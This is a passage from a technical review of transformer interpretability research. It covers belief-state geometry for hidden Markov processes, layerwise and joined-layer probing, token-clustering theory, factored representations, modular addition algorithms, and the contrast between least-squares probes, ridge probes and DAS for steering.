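The last layer's output at one position goes only to the unembedding. It doesn't reach later positions, because they get information about this one through attention, and attention in the last layer uses the residual stream as the previous layer left it. The last layer could therefore erase the difference between a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 without making predictions worse.

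It could also keep the difference, since 64 dimensions have ample room for a four-dimensional belief. Optimal prediction allows both outcomes, so neither would count against the theory.

Shai and colleagues expect that a network trained to predict several tokens at once would need the same belief states but spread them differently over its layers. With RRXOR, its final layer would have to keep some distinctions that next-token training lets it drop. They also cite earlier work on language models, in which the residual stream predicted distant tokens best in the middle layers.

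### The layerwise results

The RRXOR network had the same four-layer design as the 2024 Mess3 network. Shai and colleagues fitted one probe to each layer's stream and another to the concatenated streams of all layers. No single layer represented RRXOR's 36 belief states well, but the concatenated streams did, whereas individual layers were enough for Mess3.

If a layer had given each of the 36 belief states its own vector, the same for every past that leads to that state, a linear probe could probably have fitted them. The single-layer probes failed, so each layer probably either merged some belief states or produced vectors that also varied with details of the past that don't affect the belief state.

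The researchers tested whether the joined layers held more than the next-token prediction by comparing three distances for every pair of belief states: between the true beliefs, between their representations in the transformer, and between their next-token probabilities. The distances between representations tracked the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but tracked the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

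The 0.31 adds little to the 0.95 if the represented distances come from the probe's output, as the paper's description suggests, because the researchers had already fitted that output to the beliefs. A perfect probe would score 1 on the first comparison, and its score on the second would depend only on RRXOR, not on the network. Distances in the raw activations would be a fairer test.

### More layers, more inputs

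Joining four layers gives the probe 256 inputs, so it fits 257 parameters for each belief coordinate instead of 65. RRXOR also has far fewer data points than Mess3, with only 1,046 possible sequences of up to ten tokens. If the targets were random, a regression on these points would explain about 6 percent of the variance from one layer and about 24 percent from four. This overfitting is substantial but too weak to produce the reported match.

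The probe's ability to combine layers gives it another kind of flexibility, which is harder to dismiss. Each layer computes different nonlinear functions of the tokens, even with random weights. A belief about RRXOR is also a nonlinear function of the tokens, so a probe that can combine more of these functions can construct more of the belief itself. With other HMMs, X found that an untrained network did about as well as a trained one even when the probe used a single layer.

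The joined vector also differs from the input to any part of the network. Each attention head or MLP takes its input from the stream at one depth. A joined probe can subtract the stream after layer 2 from the stream after layer 3 to isolate what layer 3 wrote, but no head or MLP can. However, attention gives later positions access to a given position at several depths, once in each attention layer. The joined vector reasonably represents the information available to those later positions if it excludes the final layer.

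Several controls would separate distributed storage from added flexibility:

- **An untrained network with the same joined probe.** This would show how much of the belief the probe can construct from random features.
- **An equal number of inputs.** One could reduce the joined vector to 64 principal components, or give a single-layer probe 192 extra nonlinear functions of that layer. If the enlarged single-layer probe did as well as the joined one, the belief would be present in that layer in nonlinear form, not spread over several.
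- **Held-out belief states.** A probe fitted on 30 of the 36 states should place the other six correctly if the geometry is real. Holding out individual sequences is a weaker test, because the same belief states appear on both sides of the split.

Shai and colleagues report none of these for RRXOR. Their shuffled-label and held-out tests cover only Mess3. They do show that the RRXOR probe error fell along with the prediction loss during training. If the probe had the same inputs throughout, its error must have fallen because training improved the representation. The fall in error does not show whether the belief is spread over layers.

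Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) ran the first control on other processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They probed transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, joining all layers by default. Randomly initialized networks fitted the predicted geometries poorly under the same procedure, which is good evidence that a probe on joined layers does not find a belief geometry in just any network.

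Their layer-by-layer errors are for the Bloch Walk, a four-token process that a single quantum bit can generate but no finite HMM can. The error was lower in later layers, and particularly low with all layers joined. Yet in this process the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the final layer has to represent it. Joining layers can evidently improve a fit even when the theory gives no reason for the belief to be spread across them. RRXOR is different because the fit failed at every individual layer.

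Where a belief appears to be can depend on the probe's size, even when the probe reads only one layer at a time. Dai and colleagues gave Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers, sequences from a three-state HMM. A probe restricted to nine principal components recovered the belief mainly in the first few layers and again in layers 20 to 26. With 243 components, it recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. A plot of probe accuracy by layer therefore reflects how prominent the belief is in each layer, as well as whether it is present.

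### Layers as time steps

A different theory does predict how vectors change with depth. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) treat the vectors of a sequence as interacting particles and the layer number as time. Their theory concerns the tokens within one sequence, unlike belief-state geometry, which compares vectors across many sequences.

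In the version with normalized vectors, the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i \sum_j A_{i,j}\, V x_j.$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, $V$ is the value matrix, and $P_i$ removes the part of the update that points along $x_i$, so $x_i$ keeps length one.

Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them alike. For example, if two tokens start at right angles, $V$ leaves vectors unchanged, and each token attends equally to both, the angle $\theta$ between them shrinks at the rate $\sin\theta$. It falls from 90 degrees to about 40 after one unit of time and to about 6 after three.

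The basic model has no MLP, uses the same query, key and value matrices in every layer, and replaces separate layers with continuous time. Under these assumptions, Geshkovski and colleagues prove that tokens tend towards clusters whose locations depend on the initial tokens and whose type depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) gives an exponential rate of clustering when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

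These results describe the limit of unlimited depth, which tokens can approach slowly. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) finds that tokens can stay in several clusters for a long time before they merge. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) derives three phases: a fast collapse onto a low-dimensional subspace, then the formation of clusters, then a slow merging into one. A real network might stop in any of these phases, and predicting which one would require knowing how much model time each of its layers represents.

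### When attention holds tokens apart

In the transformers discussed so far, the first token can attend only to itself, so repeated multiplication by $V$ turns it towards the leading eigenvector of $V$ or the opposite direction. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that if $V$ has distinct positive eigenvalues, all later tokens converge to one of these two directions from almost every starting arrangement.

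Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproved the conjecture in November 2026 with an example in the plane. Let $V$ multiply the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3. The first token settles at $(1, 0)$. Suppose the second is at $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and gives weight 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself. Its update is

$$\tfrac13(8, 0) + \tfrac23(-6.4, 1.8) = (-1.6, 1.2),$$

which is exactly twice its own vector. The update would only lengthen the vector, and normalization cancels that, so the token stays where it is.

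With suitable query and key matrices, this resting point is also stable, and tokens that start nearby move to it. In simulations where both tokens started at random positions, the second token ended off the expected axis in about 38 percent of runs. Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three clusters, each at least 90 degrees from the others. The value matrix alone therefore does not determine where tokens cluster or how many clusters remain, so a prediction for a trained model would also have to use its query and key matrices.

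### Clustering after training

A transformer that predicts well cannot have completely clustered representations at its output. If every position had the same final vector, every position would get the same next-token probabilities. Training must therefore either prevent complete clustering or lead the model to reverse it before the output.

Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, derive a reversal. In their model, attention is fixed and pulls tokens together, random noise disturbs them, and only the MLPs learn, with a penalty on large weights. Changes that an MLP makes early are mostly wasted, because attention pulls the tokens back together. The cheapest solution is to let them cluster and separate them shortly before the output. For a deep network of total depth $T$, the distance from the clustered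 state at depth $t$, measured as an energy, is at most

$$C\left(e^{-at} + e^{-a(T-t)}\right)$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $C$. This bound is small in the middle and larger at both ends. It permits an escape near the output but does not require one. A separate analysis of a single training step shows that an escape can occur. In simulations with 64 particles, the full sequence of clustering, plateau and escape appeared in every run at the standard settings, and deeper networks had longer plateaus.

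Isobe and colleagues cite only indirect evidence from pretrained models. Other researchers had removed large blocks of middle layers with little damage, found that interventions do most harm in the first and last layers, and seen vectors shift sharply at the end of multilingual models. These findings fit a long plateau followed by an escape, though Isobe and colleagues do not claim that their model explains them.

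The ease of removing middle layers fits other accounts equally well. These layers would also be easy to remove if they made only small changes to tokens that remained far apart. Measuring the angles between the tokens of one sequence at each layer would show whether the tokens move close together or stay far apart, and repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show what training contributes.

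## Experiments that choose between rival geometries

A match between a predicted shape and a trained network is weak evidence for a theory when a rival theory predicts nearly the same shape. The evidence is much stronger when one theory predicts ten dimensions and the other more than a hundred, because a single measurement can agree with only one of them.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

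Suppose a process consists of two independent HMMs with two states each, and every visible token encodes what both of them emitted. An observer gives probability $p$ to the first state of one HMM and $q$ to the first state of the other. The combined process has four states, with probabilities

$$pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q).$$

These four numbers define a point in a tetrahedron. They are linear combinations of $p$, $q$, the product $pq$ and a constant, so the beliefs form a curved surface that spans three dimensions. A network could represent that surface, or it could store only $p$ and $q$ in two perpendicular directions, so that the beliefs lie in a flat square. The square loses no information, because $p$ and $q$ determine $pq$.

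Shai and colleagues (2026) call the first option a joint representation and the second a factored one. For $N$ hidden parts with $d$ latent dimensions each, the joint representation takes $d^N-1$ dimensions and the factored one takes $N(d-1)$.

A linear probe cannot distinguish the two geometries, because the first two joint probabilities add up to $p$ and a probe can recover $p$ from either representation. The predictions differ in how many dimensions the activations occupy and in the angles between the parts.

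The factored representation is lossless only if the parts are conditionally independent, which means that each token's matrix is a tensor product of one matrix per part. A belief that starts as a product then remains one after every token:

$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\big(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}\big) = \eta_1 T_1^{(x)} \otimes \eta_2 T_2^{(x)}.$$

### Five hidden factors

The experiment used five independent factors: three Mess3 processes with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, and two copies of the Bloch Walk, the four-token process that a single quantum bit can generate. At each step, every factor emitted a sub-token, and the researchers assigned an arbitrary token to each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations. The token labels don't show which tokens share a sub-token, so the network has to infer this from the statistics.

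Each factor has three latent dimensions, so the joint representation needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and the factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$. Some of the 242 would hold little variance, so the joint representation should need 135 dimensions to capture 95 percent of the variance, while the factored one should still need 10.

The main transformer had four layers and vectors of 120 numbers, and it processed sequences of eight tokens. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to capture 95 percent of the variance in its final residual stream. This number fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11. Linear probes recovered the belief geometry of all five factors.

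A stream of 120 numbers could not have needed 135 dimensions, so this network could not have held the full joint representation. Better evidence comes from a wider model, whose vectors of 480 numbers had room for all 242 dimensions. That model still used the low-dimensional form. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

Measuring at the final layer also favours the factored prediction. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five sub-tokens, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one per factor. The final softmax requires only these logarithms, up to a shared constant. They vary in two dimensions for each Mess3 factor and at most three for each Bloch Walk, or at most 12 in total. A joint representation would therefore have more than a hundred dimensions that are unnecessary for the output. Repeating the count in the middle layers, which do not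 feed the output directly, would test the joint hypothesis more fairly.

### Testing the angles

Shai and colleagues tested whether each factor has its own subspace, which a total of 11 dimensions does not show. They generated sequences in which only one factor's sub-tokens varied while the other four repeated a fixed background sequence. They recorded the activations and subtracted the average for each background, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors. They pooled the results over many backgrounds and ran PCA. The leading components give a candidate subspace for the factor that varied.

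If the five subspaces have no direction in common, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of all of them together. For two subspaces $A$ and $B$, the general rule is

$$\dim(A+B) = \dim A + \dim B - \dim(A \cap B).$$

Before training, each factor's activations spread over about as many dimensions as the activations of all five combined, so the subspaces overlapped almost completely. After training, the dimension counts for the five factors summed to 14, and their union had 12 dimensions. The extra dimensions beyond the predicted ten seem to come from the Bloch Walk factors, which needed up to four dimensions each to reach 95 percent.

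The subspaces' dimensions sum to 14 and their union has 12, which shows that the subspaces are nearly independent but gives little information about the angles between them. Although the paper treats this addition as a test of right angles, dimensions also add up when subspaces are not orthogonal. For example, two lines that meet at ten degrees share no direction and together span a plane.

A second measure does test the angles between two subspaces, by averaging the squared cosines of their principal angles. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the larger contains the smaller. For the two lines at ten degrees, it would be 0.97. During training, this measure of overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only in each factor's first two components, which contain most of the belief geometry.

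Some of this could be chance. The trained activations occupy about 12 dimensions, and two random planes in a 12-dimensional space would have an average overlap of about 0.17. This is a more suitable baseline for the trained network than 0.017, the average overlap of two random planes in the full 120 dimensions.

### Factoring in the embedding

The factored structure is already present in the token embeddings, before any attention. After training, the embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, which means the 432 token vectors used about 12 independent directions. Successive principal components sorted the tokens by the sub-tokens of different factors. The untrained matrix had no such structure.

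If each token's vector is a sum of five parts, one for each sub-token, the vectors take up twelve dimensions. Three of the sub-tokens have three possible values each, which form a triangle and take up two dimensions. The other two have four possible values each, which form a tetrahedron and take up three dimensions, so the total is $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$.

The belief geometry alone would suggest ten dimensions. After a single Bloch Walk sub-token, the four possible beliefs lie at the corners of a flat square, which needs only two dimensions. The extra dimension separates sub-tokens 0 and 1 from sub-tokens 2 and 3. An observer needs that distinction because the two pairs change an existing belief in different ways. Apparently, the embedding stores which sub-token occurred, and later steps compute its effect on the belief.

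### When factoring costs accuracy

A factored representation can be lossless even when the factors depend on one another. In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain in which the sub-token of one factor selected the parameters of the next. For instance, a Mess3 factor switched among three settings of $\alpha$ and $x$. Although the factors influenced one another, each token's matrix was still a tensor product. In the trained transformer, it took ten dimensions to explain 95 percent of the variance.

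The third experiment made factoring lossy by passing the tokens through a noisy channel, which replaced each one with a random other token with probability $\varepsilon$. Because the observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the factors become correlated. Suppose a token, if genuine, gives probability 0.9 to one fact about the first factor and 0.9 to another about the second, while noise leaves both at 0.5. If the token is equally likely to be genuine or noise, each fact has probability 0.7, and the probability that both are true is $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.53$. A factored representation discards the correlation, so it gives only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

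Shai and colleagues trained models at eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. At noise levels up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they stayed close to this ten-dimensional form. At 0.1 and above, they slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss kept falling. Even at 0.5, though, the final distribution of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

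This is a fairer test than the first experiment because, with noise, the logarithm of a token's probability is no longer a sum of one term per factor. The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, strong enough to delay better predictions.

This order of learning may have a simpler explanation that requires no preference for factors. Gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss most, and in these processes the separate beliefs carry most of the predictive information, while the correlations add a little. A process in which the correlation matters more than either part could distinguish the two explanations, for example one whose next token depends on whether two hidden bits agree. A preference for factoring would still produce separate beliefs first, even though they would barely improve the predictions.

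### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on the same data gave less uniform results. A plain recurrent network with 32 hidden units matched the transformer, needing ten components to explain about 95 percent of the variance. With 64 units, it needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, spread its variance across more components even with 32 units. Probes recovered all five factors in every model.

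Like the narrower transformer, the small networks had too few dimensions for the joint representation. A plain recurrent network with 256 units had enough, yet its variance was still distributed much more like the factored prediction. This helps with the problem of the final layer, because a plain recurrent network uses the same hidden vector for its output and its memory. Its low dimension therefore describes the information it carries forward as well as the information used to predict the next token. However, the sharp plateau near ten is mainly a result about transformers.

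### When no finite HMM will do

The Bloch Walk involves a different choice, between an infinite-dimensional simplex and a flat disc. No HMM with finitely many states generates this process, so representing it as beliefs over hidden states would require the simplex. A generalized HMM, whose matrices may contain negative numbers, needs only three latent dimensions. Its predicted points lie in the disc, which is a slice through the ball that physicists use to picture the state of a quantum bit. Unlike a triangle, the disc has no corners, and each of the infinitely many points on its edge is a state of complete certainty.

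In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers and colleagues write the belief as $(1, b_x, b_z)$, where $b_x$ and $b_z$ are the coordinates in the disc. With their parameters, the matrix for token 2 is approximately

$$T^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.069 & 0 \\ 0.069 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.240 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The observer starts at the centre, $(1, 0, 0)$. A first token of 0 moves the belief up to $(1, 0, 0.275)$. If a 2 follows, multiplying by the matrix above gives $(0.25, 0.069, -0.066)$. The first entry is the probability of that token, and dividing by it gives $(1, 0.275, -0.264)$. The 2 has moved the belief right and flipped it from the upper half of the disc to the lower half.

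A network gains very little from learning this. Even at the edge of the disc, the next-token probabilities stay between 0.18 and 0.32, and knowing the state exactly would improve prediction by only about 0.03 bits per token over random guessing.

The researchers also used the Moon process, which a three-dimensional generalized HMM can generate but no finite HMM or finite quantum system can. The process's predicted beliefs lie along curves.

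The rival geometry came from a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has $4^3 = 64$ states, about the same as the number of dimensions in one layer of the networks. In both transformers and recurrent networks, a linear map from the activations fitted the disc and the Moon's curves well but fitted the classical approximation poorly. The error in fitting the disc fell by more than 80 percent within the first 20 to 40 passes through the training data, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor throughout training.

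They also compared the angle between each pair of true belief states with the angle between the same two states as the map recovers them from the activations:

| Process | R², smallest generator | R², three-token approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 (classical) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk (quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon (post-quantum) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

These R² values add little to the first result, because the researchers computed the angles after fitting the map to the same beliefs. The classical approximation is also easy to beat. After three tokens, its belief is always at one of 64 mutually perpendicular corners, so two pasts that differ in one token are as far apart as two that share nothing. There is no reason to expect a network to store pasts this way. The approximation also does worse than the smallest generator for Mess3, which is itself classical, so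 a poor score for the approximation does not indicate that a network has learned something beyond classical models.

An ordinary HMM with a moderate number of states, fitted to the Bloch Walk data, would be a harder rival to rule out. It could approximate the disc with a polygon, and its belief states might be almost indistinguishable from the predicted ones.

The experiment supports the claim that the geometry follows from the process rather than from any particular set of hidden states. The network tracks two numbers because two are enough to determine all future probabilities, and it can do so on ordinary hardware because its activations are real numbers. Riechers and colleagues point out that this gives no shortcut to quantum computing, because a general quantum memory of $N$ quantum bits can need up to $4^N$ latent dimensions. The advantage of a compact representation therefore disappears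 quickly as systems grow.

### A window of recent tokens or a fading belief

Constrained belief updating is one account of what a one-layer transformer trained on an HMM does. Dai and colleagues propose instead that the model is an n-gram predictor, which uses only the last $n$ tokens.

They distinguish two ways to describe such a window. A linear description lists each token separately, so with three possible tokens and a window of eight, it has $8 \times 3 = 24$ entries. A tabular description has one entry for every possible window, or $3^8 = 6{,}561$ entries. They prove that the best next-token probabilities are a linear function of the tabular description, and that one MLP-style layer can turn the linear description into the tabular one.

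This suggests that attention collects the recent tokens and the MLP converts the list into something like a lookup table. To test this, they examined their one-layer model of a three-state, three-token HMM. Attention concentrated on about the last six tokens. They fitted a probe from the stream after attention to the linear description, then applied the best linear predictor for that description. They compared this combined map with the model's own map from the stream to the output scores. The difference between the two maps shrank as the window grew and levelled off at about six tokens. With a window of eight, the maps were nearly the same.

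The two descriptions also did well at different stages:

| Comparison with the trained model | Linear description | Tabular description |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the stream after attention (cosine) | rises to 0.95 | levels off at 0.76 |
| Output scores (cosine) | falls to 0.97 | about 1.0 |

The values in the table show the trend as the window grows. After attention, the model resembles a sum over separate tokens, and at the output it resembles the full table.

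Piotrowski and colleagues found a similar sequence, in which attention adds one contribution per past token and the MLP bends the result into the Bayesian belief. The constrained belief is in fact a linear function of the list of past tokens, so the two accounts agree on the general form of the computation. They differ in the details:

| | Constrained belief update | Linear n-gram predictor |
|---|---|---|
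| What sets the weight of an old token | Eigenvalues of the hidden transitions | Whatever minimizes the prediction loss |
| Noisier tokens, same transitions | Same rate of decay | Slower decay |
| Reach | All past tokens, ever more weakly | The last $n$ tokens |
| Dimensions, with three tokens and three states | 2 | Up to $2n$ |

The last row is evidence against a literal reading of the n-gram account. If attention stored six tokens separately, the token information would span 12 dimensions. In the Mess3 model, Piotrowski and colleagues found only three clusters of value-output vectors, one per token value, at the corners of a triangle. Because that head maps every past 0 to the same direction, it cannot store six tokens separately. The comparison of output maps does not depend on separate storage, because the residual stream only has to contain the particular weighted sum that the predictor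 uses.

The effect of noise, by contrast, is evidence against constrained belief updating. Dai and colleagues trained models on HMMs with the same level of randomness in the hidden transitions but different amounts of noise in the tokens, and the attention window grew as the tokens became noisier. That theory implies no such change, because its rate of decay depends only on the transitions. The change is expected if the weights are chosen to minimize the loss. When tokens are clear, the latest one nearly determines the hidden state and older ones are redundant, but combining more of them helps when they are noisy.

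This observation fits the Mess3 results, in which the constrained belief matched well for noisy tokens and less well for clear ones. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers judged the windows from attention plots and did not measure decay rates or compare them with the eigenvalues.

A related experiment varied the randomness of the hidden transitions, but it cannot support either account because the paper describes the effect on mixing inconsistently. The paper reports that the window grew as the transitions became more random, and attributes this to slower mixing, meaning that the process takes longer to forget its state. Elsewhere, it associates more random transitions with faster mixing. If mixing was in fact faster, the window grew as old tokens became less relevant, which neither account would predict.

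No published experiment was designed to distinguish constrained belief updating from weights fitted to the loss. A direct test would measure how fast attention decays in Mess3 models with the same $x$ and different values of $\alpha$. A constant decay ratio of $1-3x$ would favour constrained belief updating, while a ratio that falls as tokens reveal more about the hidden state would favour weights fitted to the loss.

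### Modular addition

Two rival algorithms for modular addition start from the same arrangement of embeddings. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, as on a clock, where 10 hours after 8 o'clock is 6 o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this, and found that its embeddings place the numbers around circles. On one of these circles, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, so its coordinates are $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$.

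Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that circular embeddings can serve two different procedures. The clock adds the angles. To do so it multiplies coordinates, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. The result is a point on the circle at angle $w(a+b)$. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

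The pizza avoids these multiplications by taking the midpoint of the two embeddings:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the lines cut the disc into slices. On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the vertical line. The first two are above the centre and the third is below it. An MLP can ignore the side by taking absolute values, and the resulting score is approximately

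$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is a weakness of the method. It falls from 0.87 for 2 and 4 to 0.5 for 1 and 5, and to zero for 0 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle. The network needs other circles, with other values of $k$, to handle pairs that are nearly opposite on this one.

The embeddings don't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza, but the formulas imply two tests that do. The first is whether the correct answer's score changes with the difference between the inputs. The score shrinks in the pizza as the inputs move apart on the circle, but it stays constant in the clock. The second test compares the gradients of the score with respect to the embeddings $E_a$ and $E_b$. These gradients are identical in the pizza because it uses only the sum of the embeddings. In the clock, the cosine between them is $\cos w(a-b)$, which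 averages to about zero over all input pairs.

Zhong and colleagues found networks that used the clock, networks that used the pizza, and some that seemed to run several procedures in parallel. The architecture affected which procedure a network learned. Fixed, equal attention adds the two embeddings, which suits the pizza. Learned attention can multiply information from one token by information from the other, which makes the clock easier to build.

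Later work disputes that these are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that differences between individual neurons hide a common method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to single out one, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat neurons that share a frequency as one group. Across hundreds of trained networks, they find equivalent shapes whether attention is fixed or learned, and conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm.

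The clock and pizza scores both contain the factor $\cos w(a+b-c)$, and any method that combines evidence from several circles can use either one. In that sense, the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. But they predict different shapes where the network first combines the two numbers. The clock puts every pair on a circle, at a position that depends only on the sum, while the pizza spreads the pairs over a disc.

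## Whether the model uses the structure a probe finds

The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both start from the same circular embeddings, so finding the circle does not reveal which algorithm a network uses. Similarly, a probe can recover a belief that no later part of the network uses.

### Information that plays no part in the output

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count shapes in an image. The model gives each image patch its own position and predicts the count from one extra position, the CLS token. In the last layers, a linear probe recovered the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy from a single patch containing an object. Yet replacing that patch's vector with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. The patches can affect the output only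 through attention from the CLS token, and the count information had apparently already been transferred before these layers.

A vector can also affect the model's prediction when a probe has a low score on it. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object patches, but replacing one of those patches could change the prediction from 1 to 2.

Even at the position that produces the output, information can have little or no effect, because the remaining layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured this response in four language models. Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about one percent of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. Standard probe training does not restrict a probe to these directions.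 Adding that restriction improved the probes' typical steering effect by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, and reduced their accuracy at detecting concepts by only about 3 percent.

### Steering, swapping and searching by effect

Intervening on a vector inside the model tests a theory only if the theory predicts the resulting output. Mess3 is well suited to this because every belief implies exact next-token probabilities.

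One kind of intervention, steering, adds a vector to the activations. For a probe with a single output and weight vector $w$, the smallest addition that raises the probe's reading by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta a = \frac{\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

A swap, or interchange intervention, uses two inputs, called the base and the source. It replaces the base's component along a unit vector $v$ with the source's:

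$$\Delta a = (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

If the model uses that direction for some variable, the output should change as if the variable had taken the source's value.

A swap can fail because the researcher chose the wrong coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that computes "A and B". The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1 (false and true), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. For 1 and 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first hidden number from the second case into the first should make A true, which should change the output to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the output stays "false". The same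 swap works perfectly if the hidden numbers are first rotated back by 20 degrees.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It rotates the base and source vectors with the same orthogonal matrix, copies a chosen number of coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the matrix to bring the output closer to what the theory predicts for that swap, while keeping the network's weights fixed. DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so they may not be the directions from which a variable is easiest to decode.

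### Two probes on the 2024 Mess3 network

Emneby and colleagues compared probes with DAS on the network that Shai and colleagues trained in 2024. They took its vectors at the final layer normalization for all 9,840 sequences of up to eight tokens, and weighted each sequence by its probability.

They fitted an ordinary least-squares probe and several ridge probes, which minimize the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. They tried about a dozen values of $\lambda$ and selected the one whose probe steered best. DAS searched for two coordinates, one for each dimension of the belief triangle.

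To test the probes, the researchers started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered towards 496 targets spread evenly over it. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the network's next-token probabilities and those the target belief implies.

| Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along its directions | Angle to the DAS plane |
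|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decodes the belief about forty times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering along its plane barely changes the output. The ridge probe steers almost as well as DAS. (The decoding error for DAS comes from a linear readout fitted within its plane afterwards.)

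Two planes can meet at two different angles, and the table gives the larger one. The least-squares plane is about as far from the DAS plane as a random plane in 64 dimensions would be. The 29-degree angle between the ridge and DAS planes is harder to interpret, because several planes can pass the same swap test. If all the activations lay in one plane, and the output responded only to directions in another plane at an angle to it, swapping within either plane would have the same effect.

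A low error on new data does not show that a probe will work for steering. Emneby and colleagues fitted least-squares and ridge probes on 80 percent of the sequences and tested them on the rest. The least-squares probe had an error of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for ridge, but it still had almost no effect when used for steering.

### Why least squares favours low-variance directions

The explanation takes only one line of algebra once the activations are expressed in principal components. These components are uncorrelated, so one can solve for the probe's weight on each of them separately. Let $z_j$ be the component's value for sample $j$ and $f_j$ the target, both with their averages subtracted. The weight $w$ minimizes

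$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\text{var}(z) + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples. Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$. It divides by the variance alone, so a component with very little variance can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. Ridge adds $\lambda/n$ to the divisor, which prevents this.

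Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | High-variance component | Low-variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the target | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.125 | 10 |
| Ridge weight, $\lambda/n = 0.01$ | 0.125 | 0.001 |

On ordinary data, the low-variance component still contributes little to the least-squares reading. Its standard deviation is 0.001, so it typically changes the reading by 0.01, while the high-variance component changes it by 0.25. But to raise the reading by 0.5, the steering formula moves the low-variance component by 0.05, or fifty standard deviations, and the high-variance component by only 0.0006. If the network does not use the low-variance component, the output hardly changes. With the ridge weights, raising the reading by 0.5 moves the high-variance component by about 4, or two standard deviations.

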